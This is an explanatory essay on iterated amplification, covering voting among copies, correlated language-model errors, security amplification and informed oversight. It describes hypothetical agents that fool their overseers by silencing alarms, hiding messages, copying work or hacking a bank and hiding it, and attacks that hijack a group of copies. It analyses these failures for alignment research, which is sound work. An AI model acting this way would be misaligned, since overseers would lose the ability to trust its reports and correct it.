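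Christiano added that this protection is incomplete. Real training does not maximise the score perfectly, so the agent keeps a small chance of taking a bad action, and the next round of amplification multiplies that chance. The averaging also works only if the overseer's mistakes vary from case to case, because an overseer who always overrates the same bad action teaches the agent to take it.

### A million steps without an error

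In 2016 nobody could test any of this on a capable general-purpose system. The clearest success since then is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A language model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes, and one uncorrected mistake derails the solution.

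The system made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. For every move the system kept collecting answers until one was k votes ahead of all others. If each answer is correct with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

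1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes leaves about one chance in a million of error per move, which is not quite low enough for a million moves. A lead of three leaves about one in a billion per move, or roughly one chance in a thousand of any error in the whole solution. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues set k to three and solved the puzzle without an error.

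The formula assumes independent errors and the same p for every move. In a preliminary test of two runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. In the full run, however, when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two expected from independent errors. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) were wrong about 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded long or misformatted answers and asked again, which removed some of the shared errors. Meyerson and colleagues considered this effect much more important than the small improvement in the average error rate.

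One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one. Nothing about the position explained why that move was much harder than the others. Meyerson and colleagues warned that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and suggested rephrasing the question for each vote so that the same error is less likely to recur.

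The experiment supports the arithmetic of reliability amplification under favourable conditions. Every move had one correct answer in a fixed format, so the system could count identical answers, and the copies never had to agree on one of several good plans. The position of the disks contained everything the next copy needed, so no private state was lost between steps. The researchers also supplied the strategy. In a preliminary extension to multiplication, models proposed ways to split the problem and voted on them. With enough votes, the system scored 100% on five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit ones.

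*LEAD* (2026) shows how the method can fail by comparing the Towers of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of checkers have to change places along a row. On the Hanoi puzzle with up to 12 disks, the model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, and voting worked. On the checkers puzzle most steps were nearly free of errors, but on the larger versions a few had error rates above 50%, both for o4-mini and for the newer GPT-5.2. The models made these errors consistently, so no number of votes corrected them.

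### How often language models repeat each other's mistakes

Outside such puzzles, voting among answers from one model has had mixed results. The case for it rests on an early success, in which choosing the most common of several sampled answers raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) interprets this as a sign that errors are often close to independent. But an improvement of that size only shows that many of the original errors were scattered. The errors that accumulate over rounds are the ones that survive the vote, and the improvement gives no information about those.

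*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors a model repeats in every sample stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models get larger. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a majority vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4, compared with 78.5 for a single call, because two or more runs often misread a video in the same way. Asking the model to use a different strategy on each attempt may not help either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), in which the same model tried each problem in a mathematics competition several times, rejects the idea that this would make the errors independent.

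Models that reason at length before answering are more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the model. Each model answered every problem in five benchmarks eight times in each mode. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On one mathematics set, the smaller model's rate of matching wrong answers rose from 38% to 51%. Because reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that both modes found hard, and the result held in all nine cases with enough data.

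Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the mathematics set, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned. In Christiano's notation, that makes R about 1.33, while a tenfold split makes R′ about 10. Making up for a single split would take eight nested votes, even if each removed as large a share of the errors as the first. With eight answers per vote, that requires about 17 million calls per question.

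*LEAD* offers some hope, since the steps that stopped one model on the checkers puzzle often did not stop another. A team could therefore draw its voters from different models. Training several independent agents in every round would cost more, and the evidence suggests that they would be less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they shared neither. If that pattern continues, each round of amplification would produce agents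 whose remaining mistakes are more alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also judged. The correlation between two models' errors averaged φ = 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

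k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

For nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member did so on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, about a sixth of an average judge's errors, and in the illustration above one tenth was enough to cancel the gain.

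These percentages do not carry over directly to rare failures. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. A judge that is wrong a third of the time is also very different from an agent that fails once in a thousand times. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three leading models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

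Christiano's copies also discuss the proposals before they vote, and the benign ones only have to recognise a good answer. This could improve on a plain majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, so a group that could reliably pick out the right proposal would make very few mistakes. According to Aksu, a check that accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones multiplies the odds that an accepted proposal is good by nine, as long as the checker's mistakes are independent of the proposer's.

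Independence is doubtful here too. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. A copy that shares the proposer's blind spot is likely to approve the proposal even after discussing it.

All of these studies measured ordinary mistakes, while ε in Christiano's model is the chance that a copy works against its operators. No copy in the studies was trying to win the vote for a bad answer. How often copies share malign failures depends on the cause. If chance events in a single run make one copy fail, as in the long and confused answers on the Hanoi puzzle, the other copies will usually be unaffected and can outvote it. But if training has given the agent an unintended goal, every copy has that goal and they will all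 vote the same way.

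## Making attacks harder to find: security amplification

Voting removes only the failures that copies do not share. Some inputs, such as the oddly persuasive paragraph in the tram proposal, make every copy fail. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

Christiano assumed that people are vulnerable to attack as well. Trickery, threats or a fault in the software that displays the question can make a careful person judge badly. An agent that learns to imitate her, or to win her approval, inherits this weakness. An agent that searches hard for ways to win her approval is likely to find the weakness, because some of the actions she would score highest are ones she misjudges.

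Christiano preferred to measure an agent's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, rather than by the share of such inputs. Even if only one input in a trillion is bad, someone who knows what to look for may be able to write one easily. But if the search is exponentially difficult, nobody will find one in practice.

In October 2016, Paul Christiano set the task of using an agent that answers in a second to build a system that may take a day but is much harder to attack. Each round of amplification should multiply the difficulty of an attack. If every round doubles the time an attacker needs, ten rounds increase it about a thousandfold, but if every round only adds the time the original attack took, ten rounds increase it elevenfold. Distilling the system after each round keeps the computation it needs from growing at the same pace. The agents don't need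 to become more capable, because the aim is to remove the weaknesses that came from the human.

The method needs a fairly secure agent to start with, because it can do little for one that fails on random inputs. It also doesn't fix weaknesses that the training process introduces. But it would be very useful if it worked. Searching through millions of plans for the highest-scoring one is in effect also a search for attacks on the judge, and Christiano hoped that a sufficiently secure judge would make such searches safe.

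### Meta-execution on one short sentence

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which no copy reads the whole input or follows the whole line of reasoning. Copies exchange messages containing short pieces of text and pointers to other messages or copies. A copy that receives "sort the list [a]" can read those words but not the list. It can then open the pointer, create another copy, ask a copy a question, or finish by replying to whoever asked it.

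The table shows one way the group could handle the sentence "Ann is not playing solitaire", adapted from an example of Christiano's.

| Copy | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "What does the string with characters [a] mean?" | Has other copies divide the string into words, and passes on "the sentence with words [b]" |
| 2 to 6 | One word each: "Ann", "is", "not", "playing", "solitaire" | Answer questions about their own word |
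| 7 | "What does the sentence with words [b] assert?" | Replies "that [x] has property [y]" |
| 8 | "What is property [y]?" | Replies "not having property [z]" |
| 9 | "What is property [z]?" | Replies "currently performing action [w]" |
| 10 | "What should we do, given that [x] has property [y]?" | Asks further questions about [x] and [y] as it needs them |

Copy 7 works out the grammar by asking each copy that holds a word whether that word is a name, a verb or a negation. It learns that the sentence denies something about somebody, but not what or whom. Copy 10 can act on the sentence without ever having read it.

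Messages and copies never change once created. When copy 4 answers a question about "not", the system keeps both the original, which has no memory of the question, and a new version that remembers it. Christiano chose this design so that a copy only has to know what an accurate and helpful reply would be. If copies could alter shared notes, each would also need to know what all the others were using the notes for. The first copy starts with a budget of perhaps a billion operations, uses one whenever it looks at something or sends a message, and gives part of the budget to any copy it asks for help.

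The security is supposed to come from how the messages are written. Except for the copies that look at small pieces of the input, each copy sees only what other copies have written. An attacker controls the original input, but the copies decide how to represent it and try to write only messages they can handle. To succeed, the attacker has to make them write a harmful message.

### Three ways to fool the group

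Christiano tested the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In the first, the agent fails whenever it sees or thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". A valid solution must work without anyone discovering this weakness, because the attacker may be cleverer than the defenders.

In the table, no copy sees those three words together. But the copies also write their own messages, and an attacker could try to get one of them to write the phrase. As a defence, Christiano proposed that the copies vary their wording at random, so that an attacker could not make any particular unusual phrase likely. The phrase might still turn up by chance in a long computation, but that would be a rare, random failure, which voting can remove. If the fatal phrase were as common as "one more", he thought the agent would be too insecure for security amplification to help.

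Reading a thousand-word message one word at a time would take a lot of computation. Repeated rounds of amplification spread this work out. One round can divide the message into sentences, and another can make the handling of each sentence safer by dividing it into words.

This defence is plausible because the danger comes from the sentence's exact words, which disappear when the copies turn it into pointers. An unreasonably compelling argument is harder to defend against because it persuades through its meaning. Suppose the agent is good at judging arguments written by people, and a much more capable system then writes one that would convince it of almost anything. Some copy in the group has to evaluate that argument. Christiano hoped the copies could do this abstractly, by deciding how to answer "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without unpacking all three.

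He also needed to say what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. If you knew in advance that you would hear an argument, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, you would accept X now. So he proposed that an evaluation is faulty if someone who fully understood how it went would not think she should have been persuaded. The group can apply this test by recording its evaluation as a series of abstract steps and judging the record. If a bad argument still passes, either the trick was hidden in a single step, which a further round can divide, or the record as a whole was misleading.

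The second possibility leads to what Christiano called a kind of fixed point. An attacker might construct an argument that convinces the reader, and the record of the reader being convinced might itself be convincing, and so on at every level. That argument would work after any number of rounds, so attacking the system would never become harder than finding that argument.

Christiano could not think of a plausible example, though he granted that a plainly wrong argument might have this property. He also suggested that an argument which passed every such check might be convincing for reasons that people would endorse, and he was unsure whether to call it an attack. Whether a system is secure therefore depends partly on how "attack" is defined, and a tram proposal that passed every level of review could still ruin the city.

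He thought it more likely that the group couldn't evaluate arguments abstractly and would have to read them directly. Ought's later experiments somewhat support that worry, since judges who saw one step of an argument often didn't notice missing evidence.

Christiano's last example was an appeal to a faulty intuition. Some judgments cannot be broken down further, as when a person can answer a question within twenty seconds but cannot explain the answer. Most such answers may be sound, but a few may be badly wrong. He imagined someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. An attacker could arrange a case so that the whole decision depended on that reaction.

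The group could ask about many random variants of the case, compare reactions to similar cases, look for reasons why the reaction might be unreliable, and treat it as one piece of evidence among several. These checks would catch a weakness that depends on how the question is asked, but they would do much less against a bias that affects all the variants. Here too, Christiano doubted that a reaction that passed every check should count as a vulnerability.

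He called this discussion vague but said people could test it by playing the part of the copies. They could pick a simple idea and see whether a group can make decisions without any member encountering it, even when an adversary writes the inputs. He had tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, and it made him more optimistic, but he gave no measurements.

### Counting how hard a question is to find

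In a later essay, Christiano sketched a more formal argument. It assumes that questions have measurable complexity, and that the group can split any question into less complex ones until it reaches foundational questions of complexity k⁰, which it cannot split. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. If kᴬ is greater than k⁰, the group can break a question of complexity kᴬ into pieces too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a member, and a group made of groups should be safer still.

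To define complexity, he imagined somebody asking him for a question at random. He would pick a strategy at random from all those that are not actively evil, such as typing a random string or asking about an event in his life. Half the time he would use one particular strategy: choose a random question, then choose one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

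k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that appears once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. The same scale measures an attacker's effort. If an attacker draws questions from a distribution η, the complexity of η is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions Q. Making one question a thousand times as likely as it is under µ takes about 10 bits of selection.

A subquestion is simpler than the question it came from if it could have come from many others. "When did [a] happen?" might arise in answering "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?" or "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Call the subquestion Q′ and its possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and suppose that each parent has N subquestions. Half of all draws are subquestions, so

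µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

Suppose a question is split into N subquestions. A subquestion is more probable than its parent, and therefore simpler, if the parent accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have produced that subquestion. Someone who sees only the subquestion must have little chance of guessing its parent. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, so each one must discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. If 64 equally likely questions could have produced a subquestion, it is at least twice as probable as its parent, or at least one bit simpler. A reliable drop of one bit in complexity per round would double the number of random draws needed to find an attack.

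The foundational questions must also be safe. Christiano estimated that one person writing a question every 30 seconds could produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people two million. People deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He concluded that testers could easily check the equivalent of 100 million random questions and strengthen the overseer against any attacks they found.

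He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions, or about 27 bits, would contain no attack on a careful and well-briefed person. He felt "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰, or about 100 bits, and did not know where between those numbers attacks would start to appear. Testing cannot explore much of that range. Ten people would cover about 31 bits in a year, even if they searched a thousand times more efficiently than by drawing questions at random, and every further bit doubles the work.

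Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity. He thought a better one would need a way of splitting questions in which even a small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of questions. The measure is also based on how improbable an attack is, which may be a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker needs to find it. Someone who understands the agent's weaknesses may quickly find a phrase that random drawing would almost never produce.

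The argument needs five things, and Christiano established none of them in full.

| What the argument needs | What Christiano provided |
|---|---|
| A procedure for splitting questions | Meta-execution, which he later judged insufficient on its own |
| A definition of complexity | A provisional one that he expected to replace |
| Proof that every question above k⁰ splits into simpler ones | A condition under which this holds, but no proof that real questions meet it |
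| Proof that every question below k⁰ is safe | An estimate of what a test would take, but no test |
| Proof that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do | Two ways it could fail, with no general solution |

### What the restricted overseer gives up

Discarding the five bits makes a subquestion safer, but it also removes context that could have helped to answer it. This causes the loss that Wei Dai illustrated with translation. Participants in the later discussion called the arrangement low-bandwidth oversight, as opposed to high-bandwidth oversight, in which a person reads much larger pieces of a task. If the billion common questions left to Christiano's impoverished overseer were equally likely, they would correspond to about 30 bits, slightly more than the 27 he felt safe with.

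If those questions do form a core sufficient for general reasoning, somebody could in principle record a person's answers to all of them in a giant table. A system that only looked up answers in the table could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, given enough look-ups. Christiano expected an explicit core to resemble an automated version of the way people work through philosophical questions, and he did not expect it to contain the answers. He thought finding one was the most likely way for MIRI's style of research to be useful. An explicit core might also make an agent much easier to verify.

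Even a sufficient core may take an impractical route to ordinary skills. For example, the group might need to do linguistic research to rebuild the ability to translate, and machine learning systems may learn to do that research long after they learn to translate. Christiano accepted, as a general restriction on iterated amplification, that the learning method must also be able to learn every ability the group needs along the way.

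Correcting mistakes also becomes harder, because a copy that sees one word at a time cannot tell when a finished sentence sounds wrong. A programmer debugging translation software can notice this and trace the error back through the program.

In 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the comments on the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, one participant argued that the scheme could either divide tasks finely enough to be aligned or divide them less finely and match the best available performance, but not both. Christiano replied that people are one example of a useful but potentially malign source of data, and that each such source needs its own solution. He also narrowed his claim of competitiveness considerably, saying that he was trying to compete only with particular training techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

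### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Wei Dai argued that the loss would extend to corrigibility. To divide a request properly, a person has to understand what the user means, judge what would help while leaving the user in control, and know how to do the work. As with translation, she may be able to use much of this knowledge only when she sees the whole request.

An overseer who sees only fragments would therefore become too literal. People who know a language only shallowly often fail to notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so the overseer would not know when to ask for clarification. It could consult people outside the system, but it would face the same dilemma. Large questions might corrupt those people and teach the system a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small questions would not draw out everything the system needed. Wei Dai also doubted that a group of literal-minded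 copies would learn from outside sources any more safely than ordinary machine learning would.

In the discussion that followed, he gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that she would object. Christiano regarded this as a failure of competence that a reasonably able system would avoid. He would consider the AI incorrigible only if, for instance, it concealed the hack because it knew she would otherwise correct it. He hoped to find a core that would never resist correction, however many rounds of amplification it went through, and that would understand users better as it grew. He was not optimistic about finding one that understood them well from the start.

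Wei Dai then wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant. He had relied on the list in *Corrigibility*, which includes helping people make better decisions and acquire resources, tasks that seemed to require something close to human ability. Christiano explained that he meant helping as well as the AI's abilities allowed. He conceded that the essay had been unclear and he still had no simple definition. In response to Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Christiano also agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and that no known training method could be trusted to ensure it.

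The clarification weakens the objection because the small questions no longer need to preserve a full understanding of the user. They might still preserve an intention not to resist correction. But the system must understand enough to recognise when it needs correction, and Christiano acknowledged that Wei Dai's concerns applied most directly to reaching that level of competence.

Another participant suggested preparing the overseer in advance. Because the core is finite, researchers could spend a long time working out how to answer its questions and then train people to do so. Wei Dai replied that those people would be acting as "human transistors", and asked why the researchers shouldn't write a program instead. Christiano answered that the researchers might devise a method that works but is far too slow to run, and amplification could turn it into a fast one. He added that a person who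 handles even small messages can express much more than hand-written code. Christiano awarded $5,000, half the prize money, to Wei Dai's essay and the surrounding discussion.

### When corrigible members form an incorrigible group

A further $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, who argued that an attacker could take over the whole system without corrupting any copy. Meta-execution is Turing complete, so a suitable arrangement of copies could carry out any computation a computer can. An input might therefore lead the copies to run it as a program. Each copy would perform a small, innocent operation, such as reading a symbol or passing on a number, while the attacker chose the result.

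Langlois pointed out that systems often acquire this power by accident, and he compared the danger to return-oriented programming, a known attack on ordinary software. The attacker gains some control over the order in which the computer runs fragments of the existing program, without adding any code. Although the fragments are harmless in their original places, the attacker can often combine them to perform any computation.

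The designers might have to accept that such inputs exist and hope that they are hard to find. William Saunders, another participant, added that restricting what each copy sees could then weaken the system as a whole, even though it would protect the individual copies. A copy that reads a whole message may notice that it looks like a program, but a copy that reads only one symbol can't.

Christiano named two ways a group could go wrong even if all its members behaved well. One is a form of selection, in which the patterns of thought that spread most easily through the group might come to pursue goals of their own. He thought applying security and reliability amplification to groups of copies could probably solve this, though he found the problem confusing and had no good tools for analysing it.

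The other requires no attacker and no selection. One copy asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of her values. Another asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Both questions seem innocent, but the second sets the group pursuing a fixed description. If the description is slightly wrong, her attempts to correct it become obstacles. Christiano later said that the second question would never be robustly safe, even with a very good description of her values.

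He suggested that the copy should ask what it ought to do, given that the description is its best guess about her values, which leaves room for finding out more. A copy reasoning backwards from the goal should also notice and reject any step meant to prevent the user from interfering. But he did not know exactly what rules the overseer would have to follow.

Christiano observed a gap in the amplification step of the induction, which is that a person with good intentions can carry out a long computation whose result is not aligned with them. He considered requiring the induction to preserve a stronger property than alignment, or changing how the copies work together. Either way, the human would need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and he regarded this as an important unsolved theoretical problem.

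Christiano later added a note to his original essay on security amplification, saying that he still found the basic approach plausible but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He gave no reason in the note. In the discussion of the prize, he told a participant that their earlier comment had ruled out some lines of argument about security amplification and forced him to lower his overall goals, though he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He did not mention meta-execution there, so it is uncertain whether this remark is connected to the note. The loss of skills would also explain the words "on its own", because a group that only divides questions cannot recover knowledge that none of the pieces contains.

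## Informed oversight: judging an agent that may know more than its judge

A team that rarely fails and is hard to attack can still lack knowledge that the agent has. For example, the agent may notice that the bus strike explains the ridership figures when the planner's team does not. Informed oversight is meant to give the team that knowledge.

### A copied painting and a computed string

Christiano stated the problem in 2016 with two parties, A and B. A, the agent in training, receives an input x and produces an action A(x). B, the overseer, scores the action, and training searches for a version of A that earns high scores. U(x, A(x)) is how good the action really is, and B's scores should lead A to maximise U "to the best of A's ability".

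One of Christiano's examples was an AI meant to produce original art. The overseer cannot tell from a finished painting whether the agent copied it from an obscure work. If the score depends only on the painting, a good copy scores as high as an original and is probably easier to make. Sometimes the overseer can find out, for instance if the agent keeps a record of the pictures it looked at. But the obscure work may be stored in the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then there is no record to check. He thought there might be inherent limits on delegation of this kind.

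*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) gives simpler versions of the problem. One uses SHA-256, a function that is easy to compute but nobody knows how to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants a random string of bits. The agent could toss a coin for each bit, or it could choose a shorter secret string, put three ones in front of it and run the result through SHA-256. The two outputs look equally random, so the overseer has to give them the same score, although the agent knows which method it used. A picture of a cat with a hidden message poses the same problem.

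### Why a smarter overseer may still not know

In these puzzles the overseer can be smarter than the agent. According to jessicat, the score needs to be an efficient estimate of U relative to the agent, which means that the agent cannot predict from what it knows that the score will be too high or too low. If it is, maximising the score and maximising U are the same task as far as the agent can tell. Christiano put a similar condition on rewards. They don't have to capture people's preferences perfectly, but if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one people would prefer.

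An overseer that is generally more intelligent than the agent may still not know everything the agent knows about a particular action. Suppose the agent solves a large Sudoku that has many solutions and submits only some of the entries. The overseer is a better solver and can find solutions of its own, but most of them don't match the agent's entries. It may be unable to tell whether those entries fit into any complete solution, while the agent knows that they do because it has found one.

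A commenter on Arbital's copy of *Informed oversight* distinguished the Sudoku case from the hidden-message case. An agent that solved the Sudoku can prove it by showing the rest of the grid, so it's easy to reward. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. There may be a short proof that it does contain one, but an agent that wants a high score has no reason to supply it. The commenter expected realistic cases to have many arguments on both sides, so the overseer would still have to get the agent to reveal the arguments against its own output.

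### Defending a network

Wei Dai wrote that he had never really understood why it mattered whether an AI could create original art, and asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano referred him to his 2019 statement of the problem, in which an agent defends a computer system. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks harmless can do serious damage. The overseer therefore has to understand everything the agent understands, as well as see everything it sees.

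The agent does not have to start out hostile to mislead its overseer. Suppose the owner of the network gives it a high reward whenever she sees no sign of a successful attack. The agent searches for actions that keep her from seeing such signs, which could mean stopping attackers or disabling her alarms. Similarly, an agent that she rewards for acquiring resources could convince her that she has resources she doesn't have.

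Wei Dai also asked how the agent could come to understand more than an overseer with the same data and more computing power. Christiano answered that training on a large body of data adjusts the agent's parameters to favour whatever reasoning leads to successful actions. After training on millions of network logs, for example, the agent might respond to a faint pattern that precedes a break-in. The team can read the same logs but might never notice the pattern. Christiano thought access to the training data was a reason to believe the problem might be solvable, but he saw no guarantee that the team's explicit procedure would find everything the agent had learned. His formal condition of ascription universality and later work on eliciting latent knowledge both address this gap.

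Chatbots already present a mild form of the problem. Users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often without seeing the web pages the chatbot read to produce it, and developers may use those ratings in training.

### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

The simplest remedy is to give a low score to any action whose rationale the overseer cannot follow. Wei Dai asked why this would not work. It would limit the agent to the overseer's level at first, but later rounds of amplification would raise that level.

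Christiano replied that this approach gives up competitiveness. Suppose a firewall configuration works well in practice, but finding out why is very hard. An overseer that insists on understanding it will reject it. The team may understand it several rounds later, but by then the agent could have found subtler configurations that the team still can't understand, so the team may never catch up. Meanwhile, a rival that rewards whatever works can use everything its agent has learned. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he imagined an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People who always refuse such advice permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

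The rule is also hard to state. Christiano pointed out that any action has some consequences that people understand and others that they don't, so the network's owner cannot set aside a class of actions that she understands completely. If the agent proposes something unacceptable for reasons she can't see, she doesn't know to penalise it.

A competitive overseer might therefore judge the firewall by its results and give it a high score if a month passes without an alarm. But the agent may know that the firewall works, or it may know that the new configuration prevents the alarm from going off. She would give the same high score in both cases, so the deception problem recurs.

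Wei Dai had assumed that the overseer would judge by foresight, because Christiano's earlier essays described her as rewarding an action only if she could anticipate good consequences herself. Christiano said that informed oversight was about making sure she could anticipate them. If a model trained on past data can predict that an action will turn out well and the overseer can't, the agent has no incentive to use its understanding on her behalf. Even an overseer who relies on foresight will sometimes reason that similar actions have worked before, which brings back some of the risk of judging by results.

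Wei Dai objected that people run the same risk when they make their own decisions. An administrator with a faulty attack detector may try several defences, happen on one that silences the detector, and then use it everywhere. Christiano had already said that people usually understand why their sophisticated decisions work, unless they get unlucky or run a very powerful search. The risk grows with the amount of search. If one configuration in a million silences the detector, an administrator who tries ten has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one. A training process that tries ten million will find ten on average, and it will reinforce them if they earn high scores.

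An agent trained to imitate the team's answers has no score to inflate. Christiano agreed that its training signal would not require informed oversight, but said that inner alignment still would, because the agent may develop aims of its own. Wei Dai asked what reinforcement learning could add if the team can already demonstrate the performance it wants. Another participant answered that, with limited computing power, finding an action the team approves of may be much easier than reproducing what the team does. Christiano did not see how imitation alone could be competitive unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing.

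His case for including informed oversight in the training signal therefore depends on two empirical claims: that reinforcement learning has a large advantage over imitation, and that much of this advantage comes from actions the team cannot evaluate for itself. If the first is false, the planner loses little by imitating her team instead, and if the second is false, she loses little by rejecting actions that puzzle her.

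### Reading the agent's reasoning

An overseer that sees how the agent chose its action has all the information the agent used. In the string puzzle, it would see whether the agent ran SHA-256. But jessicat points out that the overseer then has to understand something about how the agent's mind is organised. jessicat would prefer a solution that needs only weak assumptions about that. In the string puzzle, the overseer could reward the agent for generating its bits in a provably random way, but this does not work for problems that differ much from it.

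Christiano hoped that an overseer smarter than the agent could watch it think. Defenders are usually at a disadvantage because they have to guard every weak point, while an attacker needs only one. If the overseer can see which weak point the agent is considering, it can concentrate on defending that one.

Wei Dai replied that the agent might never think about an attack. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Suppose a line of thought about an unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment and so earns a very high score. Training will then produce agents that follow that line of thought. An overseer that reads their reasoning will find no plan to deceive anyone, because the training process found the flaw, rather than the agents.

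Another participant, who was working on a scheme of this kind, proposed that the overseer also inspect how the agent had developed. The overseer could keep earlier versions of the agent, find the last one it could still oversee, and resume training from there with a correction. A binary search would find that version among a thousand in about ten inspections. The overseer would not have to catch the problem at once, but training must change the agent gradually enough that a team built from some earlier version can always understand the current one.

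Wei Dai doubted that future training methods would be so gradual. He imagined an algorithm that recognises where training is heading and jumps directly to the result. He also asked how the overseer would look for attacks, and how it could be sure of catching them all without rejecting too many good agents. The other participant called this "the hard part" and said it was still a very open question.

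Much of this sounds like research on transparency, the attempt to make a model's internal workings understandable. Christiano used a separate name because people pursue transparency for many purposes. He also thought a solution to informed oversight might look nothing like existing techniques.

### Asking for explanations

Wei Dai also suggested that the agent submit an explanation with each action, which the overseer could use as a hint. Christiano saw two problems. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent that wants approval won't volunteer one. A hint also may not be enough to convey some of the agent's knowledge, which consists of complicated regularities in the training data. A second agent could address the first problem by arguing against the proposed action, as in debate, but Christiano noted that this leaves open whether debate works.

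Christiano had considered adding a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's score, but the size of the bonus is hard to set. Suppose a bad action scores 0.9 if the agent keeps quiet and 0.2 if it explains what is wrong. A bonus of 0.5 raises the score of the explained action to 0.7, so the agent still keeps quiet. A bonus of 0.8 raises it to 1.0, so the agent explains. But the explained bad action now scores higher than a good action that scores 0.9 and needs no explanation. Any bonus large enough to make the agent explain has this effect. An agent that chooses both the action and the explanation will look for actions with a lot to explain, as noted in the comment on the Arbital entry.

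In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tries to remove the conflict by letting the overseer learn over time. The overseer scores the action before it reads the explanation, but remembers all earlier explanations. It gives the bonus only for information it did not already have and could not have worked out.

Suppose the agent finds a way to silence an alarm. The first time, its best move is to do this and explain the trick, because it receives a high score for an action that looks good and a bonus for explaining why the action is bad. The next time, the overseer recognises the trick, so both the action and the explanation score poorly. The agent treats each action as a separate episode, so it gains nothing by saving the explanation for later. To avoid damage from the first attempt, the overseer could read the explanation before carrying out the action.

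Each explanation has to cover a whole class of tricks, because an agent that explains only how it silenced one alarm can earn the reward again by explaining how it silenced the next. Saunders acknowledged that training would be much harder, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. An agent might also learn to carry out a deception long before it learned to explain it, and during that time nobody could detect that it was misaligned. The proposal does not help with deceptions that the agent can never explain in general terms.

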